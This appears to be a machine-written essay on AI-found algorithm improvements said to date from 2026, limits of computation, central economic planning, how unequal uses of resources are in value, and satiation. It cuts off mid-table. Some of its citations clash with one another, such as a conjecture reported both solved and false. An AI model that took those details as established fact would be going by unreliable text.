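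In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found better methods for many more long-studied problems. The textbook way to multiply two matrices with n rows and columns takes about n³ steps, and by 1987 researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.376. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) describes the gains of the following decades as fairly modest, and the exponent in 2024 was still 2.372. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method with an exponent just above 2.25, as Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). For matrices with a million rows, the new method takes about a fifth as many steps as the 2024 one, ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous. Fortnow adds that the AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

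Two more results followed in November. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins every point in a network, such as cables between towns. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the problem had been open for decades and that the main ideas came from an AI model. The practical gain is small, because the best earlier method without random choices was slower only by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build. But anyone can check that the new method is optimal. A program has to look at every link at least once, so no future method can be faster by more than a constant factor.

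The other result concerns linear programming, the problem of choosing quantities to maximise a weighted total without exceeding fixed limits. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier efficient methods could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. OpenAI's new method is "strongly polynomial", meaning that its number of steps depends only on the number of quantities and limits. The related advances listed in Kalai (2026), *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, include an efficient way to find the best strategy in a class of two-player games.

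AI also overturned some widely held beliefs that existing methods were close to the best possible. One example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A known method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and most experts thought that no method could have a smaller exponent. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old note endorsing that belief, then reported that Anthropic had found a method with exponent 1.9992. For a list of a trillion numbers, this saves about 2% of the steps, before constant factors. But researchers had relied on the old belief to argue that some 15 to 20 other problems had no faster methods either, and those arguments no longer hold.

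### Why nobody can certify the best program in general

A sufficiently clever AI could sometimes improve a program until it was the best possible, and prove that it was, as with the spanning tree. But two results from the theory of computing show that there is no general way to do this.

No program can work out, for every text, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose someone had such a program, say, 1,000 characters long. With a few extra lines, it could go through all possible texts in order and print the first one that needs a program of more than a million characters. The extended program might have only 1,100 characters, yet it would print a text that no program under a million characters can print, which is a contradiction. Testing every shorter program doesn't work either, because some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can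 tell which. A programmer who finds a shorter program knows it is an improvement, but usually can't rule out one that is shorter still.

The other result, which Manuel Blum proved in 1967, is that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves one of them, another takes at most the logarithm of the first program's time on all large enough inputs. If the first takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on an input large enough for both comparisons, the second takes at most 1,000 and a third at most 10. Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the programs in this sequence get longer and that no procedure can generate the sequence. But Blum constructed these problems for his proof, and nobody has found an everyday problem that behaves this way.

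Hutter describes a single program that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best program for it. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that a problem is well-defined if one can formally prove its solutions correct and quickly compute limits on how long they take. Blum's theorem does not rule out such a program, because Hutter considers only programs that come with these proofs.

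The program starts with any correct method, however slow, and does three things at once. It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs, and looks for ones that show some other program gives the same answers within a stated time. It spends another 10% working out those time limits for the input at hand. With the remaining 80% it runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes. Hutter proves that

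total time ≤ 5t + d × (time needed to compute t) + c

where t is the proven time limit of any program that qualifies, including the best one. The constants c and d don't depend on the input, so for large enough inputs Hutter's program is only about five times slower than the best provable one. If a much faster way to multiply matrices exists, the program will eventually use it, even if no human ever finds it.

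Unfortunately, "eventually" means after a very long time. The constant c covers the search through proofs, and Hutter's bound on c doubles with every extra bit of proof length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as a short sentence, the bound is roughly 10³⁰⁹ steps, and real proofs of this kind are far longer. Hutter admits that the bounds are "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning about theories of efficiency that ignore constants.

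The AI systems of 2026 do something similar without trying every proof. OpenAI's matrix method, for example, came with a proof that a computer could check. A system that guesses which programs and proofs are promising can skip nearly all the candidates on Hutter's list, but it is no longer guaranteed to get within a factor of five of the best.

### Where more capacity barely helps

Suppose someone has locked a file with a 256-bit key, and the cipher has no weakness, so the only way in is to try every key. There are 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 1.2×10⁷⁷. At one key per step and 10⁴⁷ steps a second, roughly what the Sun could power at room temperature, the search takes

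1.2×10⁷⁷ / 10⁴⁷ ≈ 10³⁰ seconds

This is nearly three trillion times the age of the universe. A machine with a million times the capacity would still need nearly three million times the age of the universe. The original machine could try every 128-bit key in under four billionths of a second, so the file's owner can offset the computing capacity of a whole star by doubling the key's length. Even the maximum computation that Krauss and Starkman calculated for the entire reachable universe would not be enough to try 2⁴⁰⁰ keys.

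A better method would help more than extra capacity. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs only about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key, which would take about 3×10²⁹ seconds at a billion steps a second. Most of these steps have to happen one after another, so a million such computers would be only a thousand times faster than one.

Most useful problems have more structure than a lock. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, gives the example of pairing off n men and n women so that everyone gets a partner they are willing to date. For 100 couples there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible pairings, far more than the number of 256-bit keys. But a standard method builds up the pairing in at most about a million steps, which an old laptop could do.

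Finding the shortest delivery route is somewhere in between. The fastest known method that guarantees the shortest route through n addresses takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). At 10⁴⁷ steps a second, the Sun-powered machine could handle about 156 addresses in one second, and a million times the capacity would add only 20 more. These are worst-case figures, though. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest, because their methods could rule out huge numbers of bad routes at once.

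The same article reports an advance on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of simple conditions. Many experts had believed that the number of steps needed in the worst cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, but OpenAI found a method whose number of steps grows more slowly. The method doesn't improve on existing ways to plan delivery routes, because translating a route problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new method will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

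A civilisation could perhaps settle for 90% of the best possible result, but approximation makes only some problems easier. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient way to do it would also give an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

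One such problem is seating guests at two tables so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. The standard method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best seating would, and guaranteeing 90% is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true. Even a nearly best solution can therefore be hard to find, although most guest lists are easier than the worst one, and choosing a good future is a different problem from seating guests.

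### Planning a whole economy

Economists have argued about a similar question for a century. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialist planners couldn't allocate resources sensibly, because without markets they would have no prices and so couldn't judge whether steel was worth more in a bridge or a tractor. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising them wherever goods ran short. This exchange became known as the socialist calculation debate.

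Leonid Kantorovich pioneered linear programming, a mathematical method that planners could use. According to *Programming the USSR*, he imagined using it to plan the whole country as well as single factories. Suppose a factory has 100 hours of machine time and 110 kilograms of cotton. A towel takes 1 hour and 2 kilograms, and a shirt takes 2 hours and 1 kilogram. If the planners value a towel and a shirt equally, the best plan is to make 40 towels and 30 shirts, which uses all the machine time and cotton. One more hour of machine time would allow another third of an item, which is the "shadow price" of an hour. Planners can use it to value the hour without a market.

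The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asks whether planners could optimise the production of 12 million products, the estimated number made in the Soviet Union in 1983. With the best guarantees Shalizi cites, computing time grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. A good program might solve a problem with 12 million variables in a second. But planners have to count each product separately in each place, because someone in Moscow can't use a coat that is in Smolensk. With a thousand places, the problem has a thousand times as many variables and takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, and finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan.

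Better algorithms have since weakened this argument. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song found a method whose running time grows roughly as n^2.37. Ignoring constant factors, this cuts Shalizi's thousand years to about five months. Planning for 12 million products in a million places, with a separate plan for each day of the year, would involve about 4×10¹⁵ variables. A Sun-powered machine doing 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations a second would need around 1,800 years with the older method and less than a microsecond with the newer one, if it could move the data that fast. Algorithms have also improved in practice. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster computers and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

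In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, a reply to critics, Shalizi (2012) calls the difficulty of planning one of "complexity, not computability". He doesn't claim that planning is impossible in principle, and he expects the range of problems that planners can handle to grow with computing power. One critic pointed out that Paul Cockshott had shown how to calculate a plan's resource needs in time nearly proportional to the number of products. Shalizi answers that this only adds up what a finished plan needs, and that the hard part is the earlier step of choosing how much of each product to make and which method to use.

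Real production also violates the assumptions of linear programming. Planners can always mix two workable plans half and half in the towel factory, but not with a steel mill, because half a mill makes no steel. Fixed costs like this are common, and there is no general efficient method for problems that include them. Markets don't solve these problems perfectly either, and Shalizi notes that they tend to produce monopolies in such industries.

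Friedrich Hayek made a different objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Planners need facts that nobody has in one place, such as which machine is about to break or which lorry is half empty. People on the spot know these things but often can't put them into a report, and the facts change before a report could arrive. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes, the price rises, and users all over the world economise, though hardly any of them know why. A faster central computer doesn't help if it never receives the information.

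Soviet planners had trouble even with the information they received. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) cites a planning researcher who complained of spending 90% of the time cleaning data and 10% building models. Factories also lied about what they had and what they could make, and Shalizi points out that there is no good mathematical way to deal with this.

Across a solar system, distance would make Hayek's problem worse. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, so a planner near the Sun would wait about eight hours for a reply. A processor running a billion steps a second would complete nearly 30 trillion in that time. A central planner could set broad targets, but local machines would have to make most of the decisions.

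### What better AI would change

Better AI would help most with the calculations. It has already improved the methods, and Fortnow now struggles to think of practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that still require an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. AI can be useful if it does well on the cases that come up, even if it can't solve the worst ones.

AI would also help with Hayek's problem, though less. It could clean the data that took up the Soviet researcher's time, watch every machine through sensors and ask people what they want. But the people and firms under the plan could also use AI to make better decisions on the spot, change their plans more often and lie more convincingly. The planner would then have more to learn, and the facts would go out of date sooner.

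If decisions have to be local, something must coordinate them. Shalizi observes that when a plan is split among many computers, each becomes very much like a firm. Trading in pairs can bring them close to consistent prices in time that grows as n², but the result depends on who trades first. AI might negotiate these trades faster and more fairly than people, but it can't make signals travel faster than light or certify the best program for every problem.

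Better AI wouldn't settle what to aim for either. AlphaEvolve works only when someone can write a program to score the results, and Kantorovich's method requires a weight for every product. In the towel factory, the best plan is 50 shirts and no towels if a shirt counts for three times as much as a towel, and 55 towels and no shirts if the weights are reversed. A computer can find either plan at once, but the mathematics doesn't determine which weights are right.

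Shalizi argues that a whole economy can't use profit as its score, as a firm can, because profit is a claim on what others produce, and it makes no sense for an economy to maximise its claims on itself. Voters could choose between summaries of plans, but officials would still have to fill in millions of details, each involving a judgement about who should get what. Leaving those details to the market isn't neutral either, since people with more money count for more. AI could ask everyone about every detail, but people disagree about what is valuable, and someone would still have to choose how to combine their answers.

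Shalizi allows one way out, which is abundance. People can eat only so many beets and wear only so many coats. If there were enough resources to give everyone as much as they wanted of everything, all the shadow prices would fall to zero. Planners would still have to make sure enough of each thing was made, but they would no longer need to decide how many towels a shirt is worth.

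## Does more capacity help if it is used badly?

Abundance would spare planners many hard choices, but it wouldn't guarantee that what they produced was worth having. Recent experience with software shows that much of the gain from extra capacity can be lost before it leads to anything people use.

### Far more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, as they took up AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They matched each programmer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The simplest tools suggest the next few lines of code, while the most advanced work through a whole task alone. For programmers who adopted every generation of tools, output changed as follows:

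| Output | Multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink towards the bottom of the table because people still had to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. In the model they fitted to the simplest tools, suppose one stage produces x times as much as before, and people at the next stage work as they always did. The next stage then produces

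(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much as before. However large x becomes, this never exceeds 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. The newer tools do better than that because they take over some of the later work as well.

The same pattern appeared in the app stores. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received roughly as many ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps on Google's store did not rise either.

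This is good evidence that a huge increase in one input can produce a small increase in finished products and no visible increase in their use. It doesn't show that the extra code was worthless, because Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people haven't had time to find them. Their data also leave out the software that companies write for themselves. Quartz (2026) points out that code may ship months after someone writes it, so delay could explain part of the gap, which could also narrow as AI takes over more of the reviewing and testing. Downloads also measure popularity rather than value, and a program that one hospital depends on may do more good than a game with a million players.

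The results also depend on who uses the tools. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers use AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones become more productive.

### The argument for better use

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Capacity is valuable only for what it brings about.
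- Uses of capacity differ enormously in value per unit.
- Growth in capacity does not by itself improve the choice of use.
- So better use can matter more than more capacity.

A civilisation that gets 1% of the possible value from each unit of resources would need at least 100 times the capacity to match one that uses its resources perfectly.

The easiest premise to accept is that capacity matters only for what it brings about, though this has to be interpreted broadly. A hospital's spare ward is worth having even in a year when nobody needs it, because it protects people against an epidemic. Some people might want to own galaxies just for the sake of owning them, in which case ownership counts as a use.

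The conclusion is only that better use *can* matter more than added capacity. A Sun-powered computer would have roughly 10²² times the capacity of today's data centres, and better use of today's machines could match that gain only if people now use them extraordinarily badly. But the two complement each other, since a civilisation with more capacity gains more from any given improvement in use. If capacity is going to grow enormously whatever anyone does, its use may be the main thing people can still influence.

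### How unequal are the possible uses?

A distribution is fat-tailed if a few cases are far larger than all the others, as with city sizes but not people's heights. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that value-efficiency is probably fat-tailed too. If so, the best uses of resources would achieve far more per unit than almost any other use that people are likely to choose.

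In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue partly from how common fat tails are. Wealth, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have them. Height does not, so the tallest person in a crowd is never twice as tall as the next tallest. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to reports of extreme experiences. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss that came with epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Taken literally, this makes those seconds about a hundred million times as good as ordinary ones, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

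None of this is strong evidence. We can infer little from the distribution of wealth about how much good a joule can do. Intensity isn't the same as value, and it has no unit, so one person may describe as "twice as intense" what another would call "slightly more" intense.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, examines an extreme version of the claim but takes no position on whether it is true. This version says that likely uses that do some good but fall well short of the best achieve, on average, less than a thousandth as much per unit as the best ones. The paper rejects one argument for this, that almost all likely arrangements of matter must be worthless because almost all possible ones are. General Motors, for example, reliably makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is one.

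The senses, however, respond roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of a light's power adds about the same amount of perceived brightness. If pleasure works like this, spending more on a single experience soon adds little. But this may hold only within one type of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is far better than eating ice cream.

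The paper also describes a hypothetical choice between ten years that are all as good as the best moments of your life so far, and three days of the best experience physically possible followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so the second option is better only if the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have known. Few people would feel confident choosing the three days. But they may be unable to imagine such an experience, and human brains did not evolve to be as happy as possible.

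MacAskill and Moorhouse have a further argument, which is that anyone who is merely unsure whether value-efficiency is fat-tailed should expect it to be, on average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use is 10 times as good as a typical one, and a 10% chance that it is 10,000 times as good. The average ratio is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009

so the unlikely case dominates. The trouble is that the result depends on what one holds fixed. If the best use counts as 1 in both cases, a typical use is worth 0.1 or 0.0001, which averages 0.09. The best use is then only about 11 times as good as a typical one is expected to be. Without an independent way to decide which use has the same value in both cases, the argument doesn't settle much.

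If all value came from computing, a physical limit on computing per unit of resources would also limit the value per unit, so the tail of its distribution would have to end somewhere.

Uses of resources almost certainly differ a lot in value, but a typical thousandfold gap is speculative. The argument for better use doesn't depend on a gap that large, because even a tenfold gap would leave a lot to gain.

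### Five factors multiplied together

Another reason to expect large differences in value between futures is that a future might have to go well in several ways at once. In a simple model, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a future a random score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, with every score equally likely. They multiply the scores to get the future's value.

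With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of a future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. Even the 99.9th percentile, which the paper treats here as the best feasible future, is worth only about 0.48. Because the scores are multiplied, one low score is enough to make a future's value low. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the last has an average score of 0.73 but a value of 0.03.

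Capacity could be one of the factors. A civilisation with all the capacity it could use would score 1 on that factor, but if it left the other four to chance, its average value would still be only 0.5⁴, or about 0.06.

The results depend heavily on assuming that the factors are independent and that a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill considers the opposite case, where a future gets the same score on every factor. This might happen if one wise or foolish group made all the decisions. The average value then rises to 1/6, or about 0.17, even though the average score on each factor is still 0.5. Averaging the scores instead of multiplying them lets the factors compensate for one another fully. The table compares the three versions.

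| | Independent, multiplied | Same score on all, multiplied | Independent, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures at least half as good as the 99.9th percentile | 1.6% | 13% | 69% |

Whether a good future is rare or common therefore depends on how the factors combine, and we can't tell from the model which way of combining them is right. Some factors seem to multiply, since even enormous scale is worth nothing if nobody in the future has a life worth living. Others can probably make up for each other in part, because most people would accept slightly less variety in exchange for much more happiness. The right rule is probably somewhere between multiplying and averaging.

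MacAskill points out that correlation could also make it better for one decision-maker to settle everything than for many to settle a piece each, because a single decision-maker might get everything right. He adds that the terrible record of centralised power is a reason to treat this argument with care.

Carl Shulman objects that a very fragile future isn't the best place to look for improvement. If value depends on a long list of factors, fixing one leaves many others wrong, and the result is still nearly worthless. The objection is convincing for 100 independent factors, where the average value is about 10⁻³⁰. But with five factors, raising a single score from 0.05 to 0.9 could rescue a future that was otherwise going well.

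The model also has no negative scores. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse acknowledges that the series leaves out futures that are worse than nothing to keep the argument focused. Including them would strengthen the case for caring about how capacity is used, because extra capacity makes a bad future worse.

### People disagree about the best use

Different moral views mostly agree on what to do for people who are poor or ill. Food, medicine and education are useful for almost any purpose, so extra capacity that provides them is welcome on nearly every view. Disagreements grow once everyone has these things and designers can build new kinds of minds.

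MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no real freedom and never grow or learn. Hedonists, who think that only the quality of experience matters, might consider this the best possible use of resources. Someone who also values knowledge, friendship and achievement would think this future lacked almost everything worthwhile. They might prefer a future of rich and varied human lives, which a hedonist would consider a huge waste of computing. People who think that wellbeing means getting what you want might favour a different design, perhaps minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy.

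It also matters whether the machines have experiences. If they don't, then to a hedonist a galaxy full of them is worth no more than one full of computers generating random numbers. There is no agreed test for experience in a machine, and building more machines doesn't provide one. If they do have experiences, owners who treat them as ordinary software might give them far worse lives than they could have had. But digital minds could soon outnumber humans, so giving each one a vote could let them control society, which would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance.

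Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, produces equally sharp disagreements. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 people with a wellbeing of 90 each or 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 2. Three ways of valuing these populations give:

| How to value a population | 10 people at 90 | 1,000 people at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's wellbeing | 900 | 2,000 |
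| Add up only wellbeing above 5, and subtract any shortfall | 850 | −3,000 |
| Average wellbeing × square root of the number of people | 285 | 63 |

The first method favours the large population, and the other two favour the small one. The first leads to what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any utopia there is a better world containing only an enormous number of lives barely worth living. Under the second method, the large population is worse than nobody at all, even though everyone in it has a life worth living.

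The draft theory in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, is meant to avoid this conclusion. Under the theory, each additional near-copy of an existing life adds less value than the last, as MacAskill explains in *The Saturation View: some responses*. A trillion identical happiness machines would then be worth far less than a trillion times the value of one, and variety would matter a great deal. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that the theory could justify making huge numbers of blissful people much worse off to give one person a tiny pleasure of a new kind.

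The choice of use matters just as much despite these disagreements. The rich human future would waste nearly all its resources if hedonists are right, and the happiness machines might do the same if hedonists are wrong. But a civilisation needn't put all its resources to the same use. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that different groups may control different shares. If value rises in proportion to resources, a group that used a fifth of them perfectly would achieve a fifth of the possible value, even if everyone else achieved nothing.

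### Would a richer civilisation choose better?

The strongest challenge to the argument is that more capacity can also help a civilisation choose well. A civilisation with plenty of computing could put much of it into research, including research on ethics, protect itself better and take longer to decide. MacAskill suggests using AI to check facts, make forecasts and advise governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), expecting that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years of thought. If so, increasing capacity would be one of the main ways to improve how it is used.

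History supports this only in part. Richer societies have paid for medicine and research, but they have also built factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900 and now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the resulting suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. That depends on how much an animal's suffering counts, but growing capacity didn't prevent the suffering, and made it possible on this scale. Knowledge also often goes unused. MacAskill notes that researchers have known for decades of voting methods much better than letting each person pick one candidate, and that major institutions have hardly adopted them.

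Safety is valuable, but it can solve only part of the problem. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would, if it survived, achieve on average 10% of the possible value. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Removing all extinction risk would raise this to 10%, but so would raising the average from 10% to 12.5%, which could be easier or harder to do.

More capacity may not give people more time, since a jump in capability could force them to make important decisions within a few years. Faster progress is also less valuable than it seems. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord contrasts speeding up progress, which brings prosperity sooner, with improving humanity's values before they become fixed, which could lead to better decisions for millions of years.

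So the premise holds as worded, because capacity doesn't improve choices by itself. It can help a great deal if people decide to use it to choose well.

#### Aiming at a narrow target

If people do make that decision, they may reach a very good future even if such futures are rare. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The low averages in the five-factor model come from picking futures at random, so they aren't a forecast for a civilisation that tries hard to do well.

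However, nobody can test whether a future is good the way an engineer can test whether an aircraft flies, and people might not agree on a test even after much more thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Even if two people became hedonists, they would still have to agree on which experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently.

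Moral facts, if there are any, might lead people to agree. But they might also seem so strange that people would ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are no such facts, it's hard to see why people with different starting points would all reach the same detailed view.

People would also have to want a good future enough to pay for it, and giving by today's billionaires offers no sign that wealth alone makes people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this giving to test the argument that the very rich run out of things to buy for themselves, and so should spend most of any further wealth on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion of that, or 6%. This is weak evidence about people who are millions of times richer, and some billionaires may be planning to give later.

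MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between groups with different values. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority keeps this galaxy and the minority gets the others, both can get nearly everything they want. A group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom might also share resources by creating beings that have both. But trade achieves much less when two groups each want all the resources for different, very specific purposes. It may also fail if a few people hold all the power, or if some groups threaten to cause suffering unless others meet their demands.

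MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. This is an informed guess, but if it is right, perfect use would make the average future 10 to 20 times as valuable. More capacity could match that gain only if value kept rising as resources grew.

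## Is surplus capacity like wealth nobody can spend?

People who own a hundred cars can drive only one at a time, and past some level more money no longer improves their lives. A civilisation might similarly reach a point where it had no use for more computing or matter, however easily it could get them.

Surplus capacity could plausibly be like wealth nobody can spend. If today's 8.3 billion people shared the Sun's output equally, each would have about 4.6×10¹⁶ watts, over 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now, and it is hard to imagine what one person would do with that much.

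The analogy assumes that a person's use for wealth runs out, which economists call satiation, and that a civilisation resembles a person in this respect. Either assumption could be wrong. Money also differs from capacity because it is a claim on what other people produce. When a billionaire leaves money unspent, the steel and labour it could have bought are free for someone else, but nobody else gets to use the sunlight that a civilisation lets escape into space.

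### Keynes on having enough

The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known account of satiation in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them raises their standing above others. He thought relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living, but that people might soon meet their absolute needs well enough to prefer spending their energy on other things. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold in a century, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week would satisfy people's wish to work.

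That week hasn't arrived. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, average working time in rich countries has fallen from more than 60 hours a week in the late 19th century to fewer than 40 today. People took some of their gains as leisure, but they also chose to consume far more. This suggests that the level of consumption Keynes predicted wasn't enough for most people, although some may be working for status, or to pay for a house where land is scarce.

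Not everyone wants unlimited wealth. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which people chose between lottery prizes, and many turned down the unlimited one. Their choices are weak evidence, though, because the prizes were imaginary and people probably thought of what money can buy today.

Keynes also made his forecast conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population. He added that it would remain reasonable to seek wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to seek it for oneself. A capability jump could upset all of this by bringing new rivalries, minds that copy themselves, and altruists with enormous projects. According to Skidelsky in *How Much Is Enough*, Keynes most valued "art, love and the quest for knowledge". Of these, only the quest for knowledge is likely to need much computing.

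### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

Economists describe satiation with a utility curve, which gives a person's wellbeing at each level of consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a common family of curves:

u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here c is consumption, with today's level set to 1, and θ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 0, utility rises in a straight line with c. As θ approaches 1, utility approaches the natural logarithm of c. For any θ above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1). When θ is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/c, and the ceiling is 1.

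| Consumption (today = 1) | Linear: c − 1 | Logarithmic: ln c | Bounded: 1 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| 10²² | about 10²² | 50.7 | just under 1 |

On the bounded curve, the eightfold rise that Keynes imagined yields 87.5% of all the gain that consumption could ever bring. Ten times today's consumption yields 90%, and a hundred times yields 99%. If energy use rose in step with consumption, a hundredfold increase for everyone alive would take about 2×10¹⁵ watts, just over 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The rest of the Sun's output could add at most the last 1% of the gain.

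On the logarithmic curve, the gains never end, but each equal gain takes ten times as much extra consumption as the last. Someone whose consumption rose by a factor of 10²² would get half of the total gain from the first factor of 10¹¹. On the straight line, every unit is worth the same, so no capacity is ever surplus.

The choice between these curves can greatly change what a civilisation should do. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses invented numbers for an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With θ at 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

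Jones also estimates how far people are from the ceiling. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If being dead counts as 0 and θ is 2, an average American's utility is then 6, and the ceiling is 7. Infinite consumption would therefore make each year of life only a sixth better.

Much of the macroeconomics literature uses values of θ above 1. Jones prefers them partly because a θ of 1 or less implies that infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing. That is a reason to distrust the logarithmic curve, but it doesn't prove that people have a ceiling. Economists can only study people at today's levels of consumption, and the formulas may be badly wrong for someone who consumes 10²² times as much.

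### New products raise the ceiling

These curves also leave out changes in what people can buy. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines that the people of the Golden Horde, one of the kingdoms that followed Genghis Khan's empire, consumed only horses. Their economists would have found that utility rises towards a ceiling as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class person today is probably better off than anyone could be with only horses, however many they had. Trammell imagines everyone in the Horde getting a million horses, so that rank doesn't affect the comparison.

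In Trammell's model, each kind of product has its own bounded curve. Suppose there are L kinds, all at the same price, and a person spreads a total consumption of C evenly over them. With θ at 2,

utility = L × (1 − L/C)

which has a ceiling of L.

| Kinds of product | Total consumption | Utility | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
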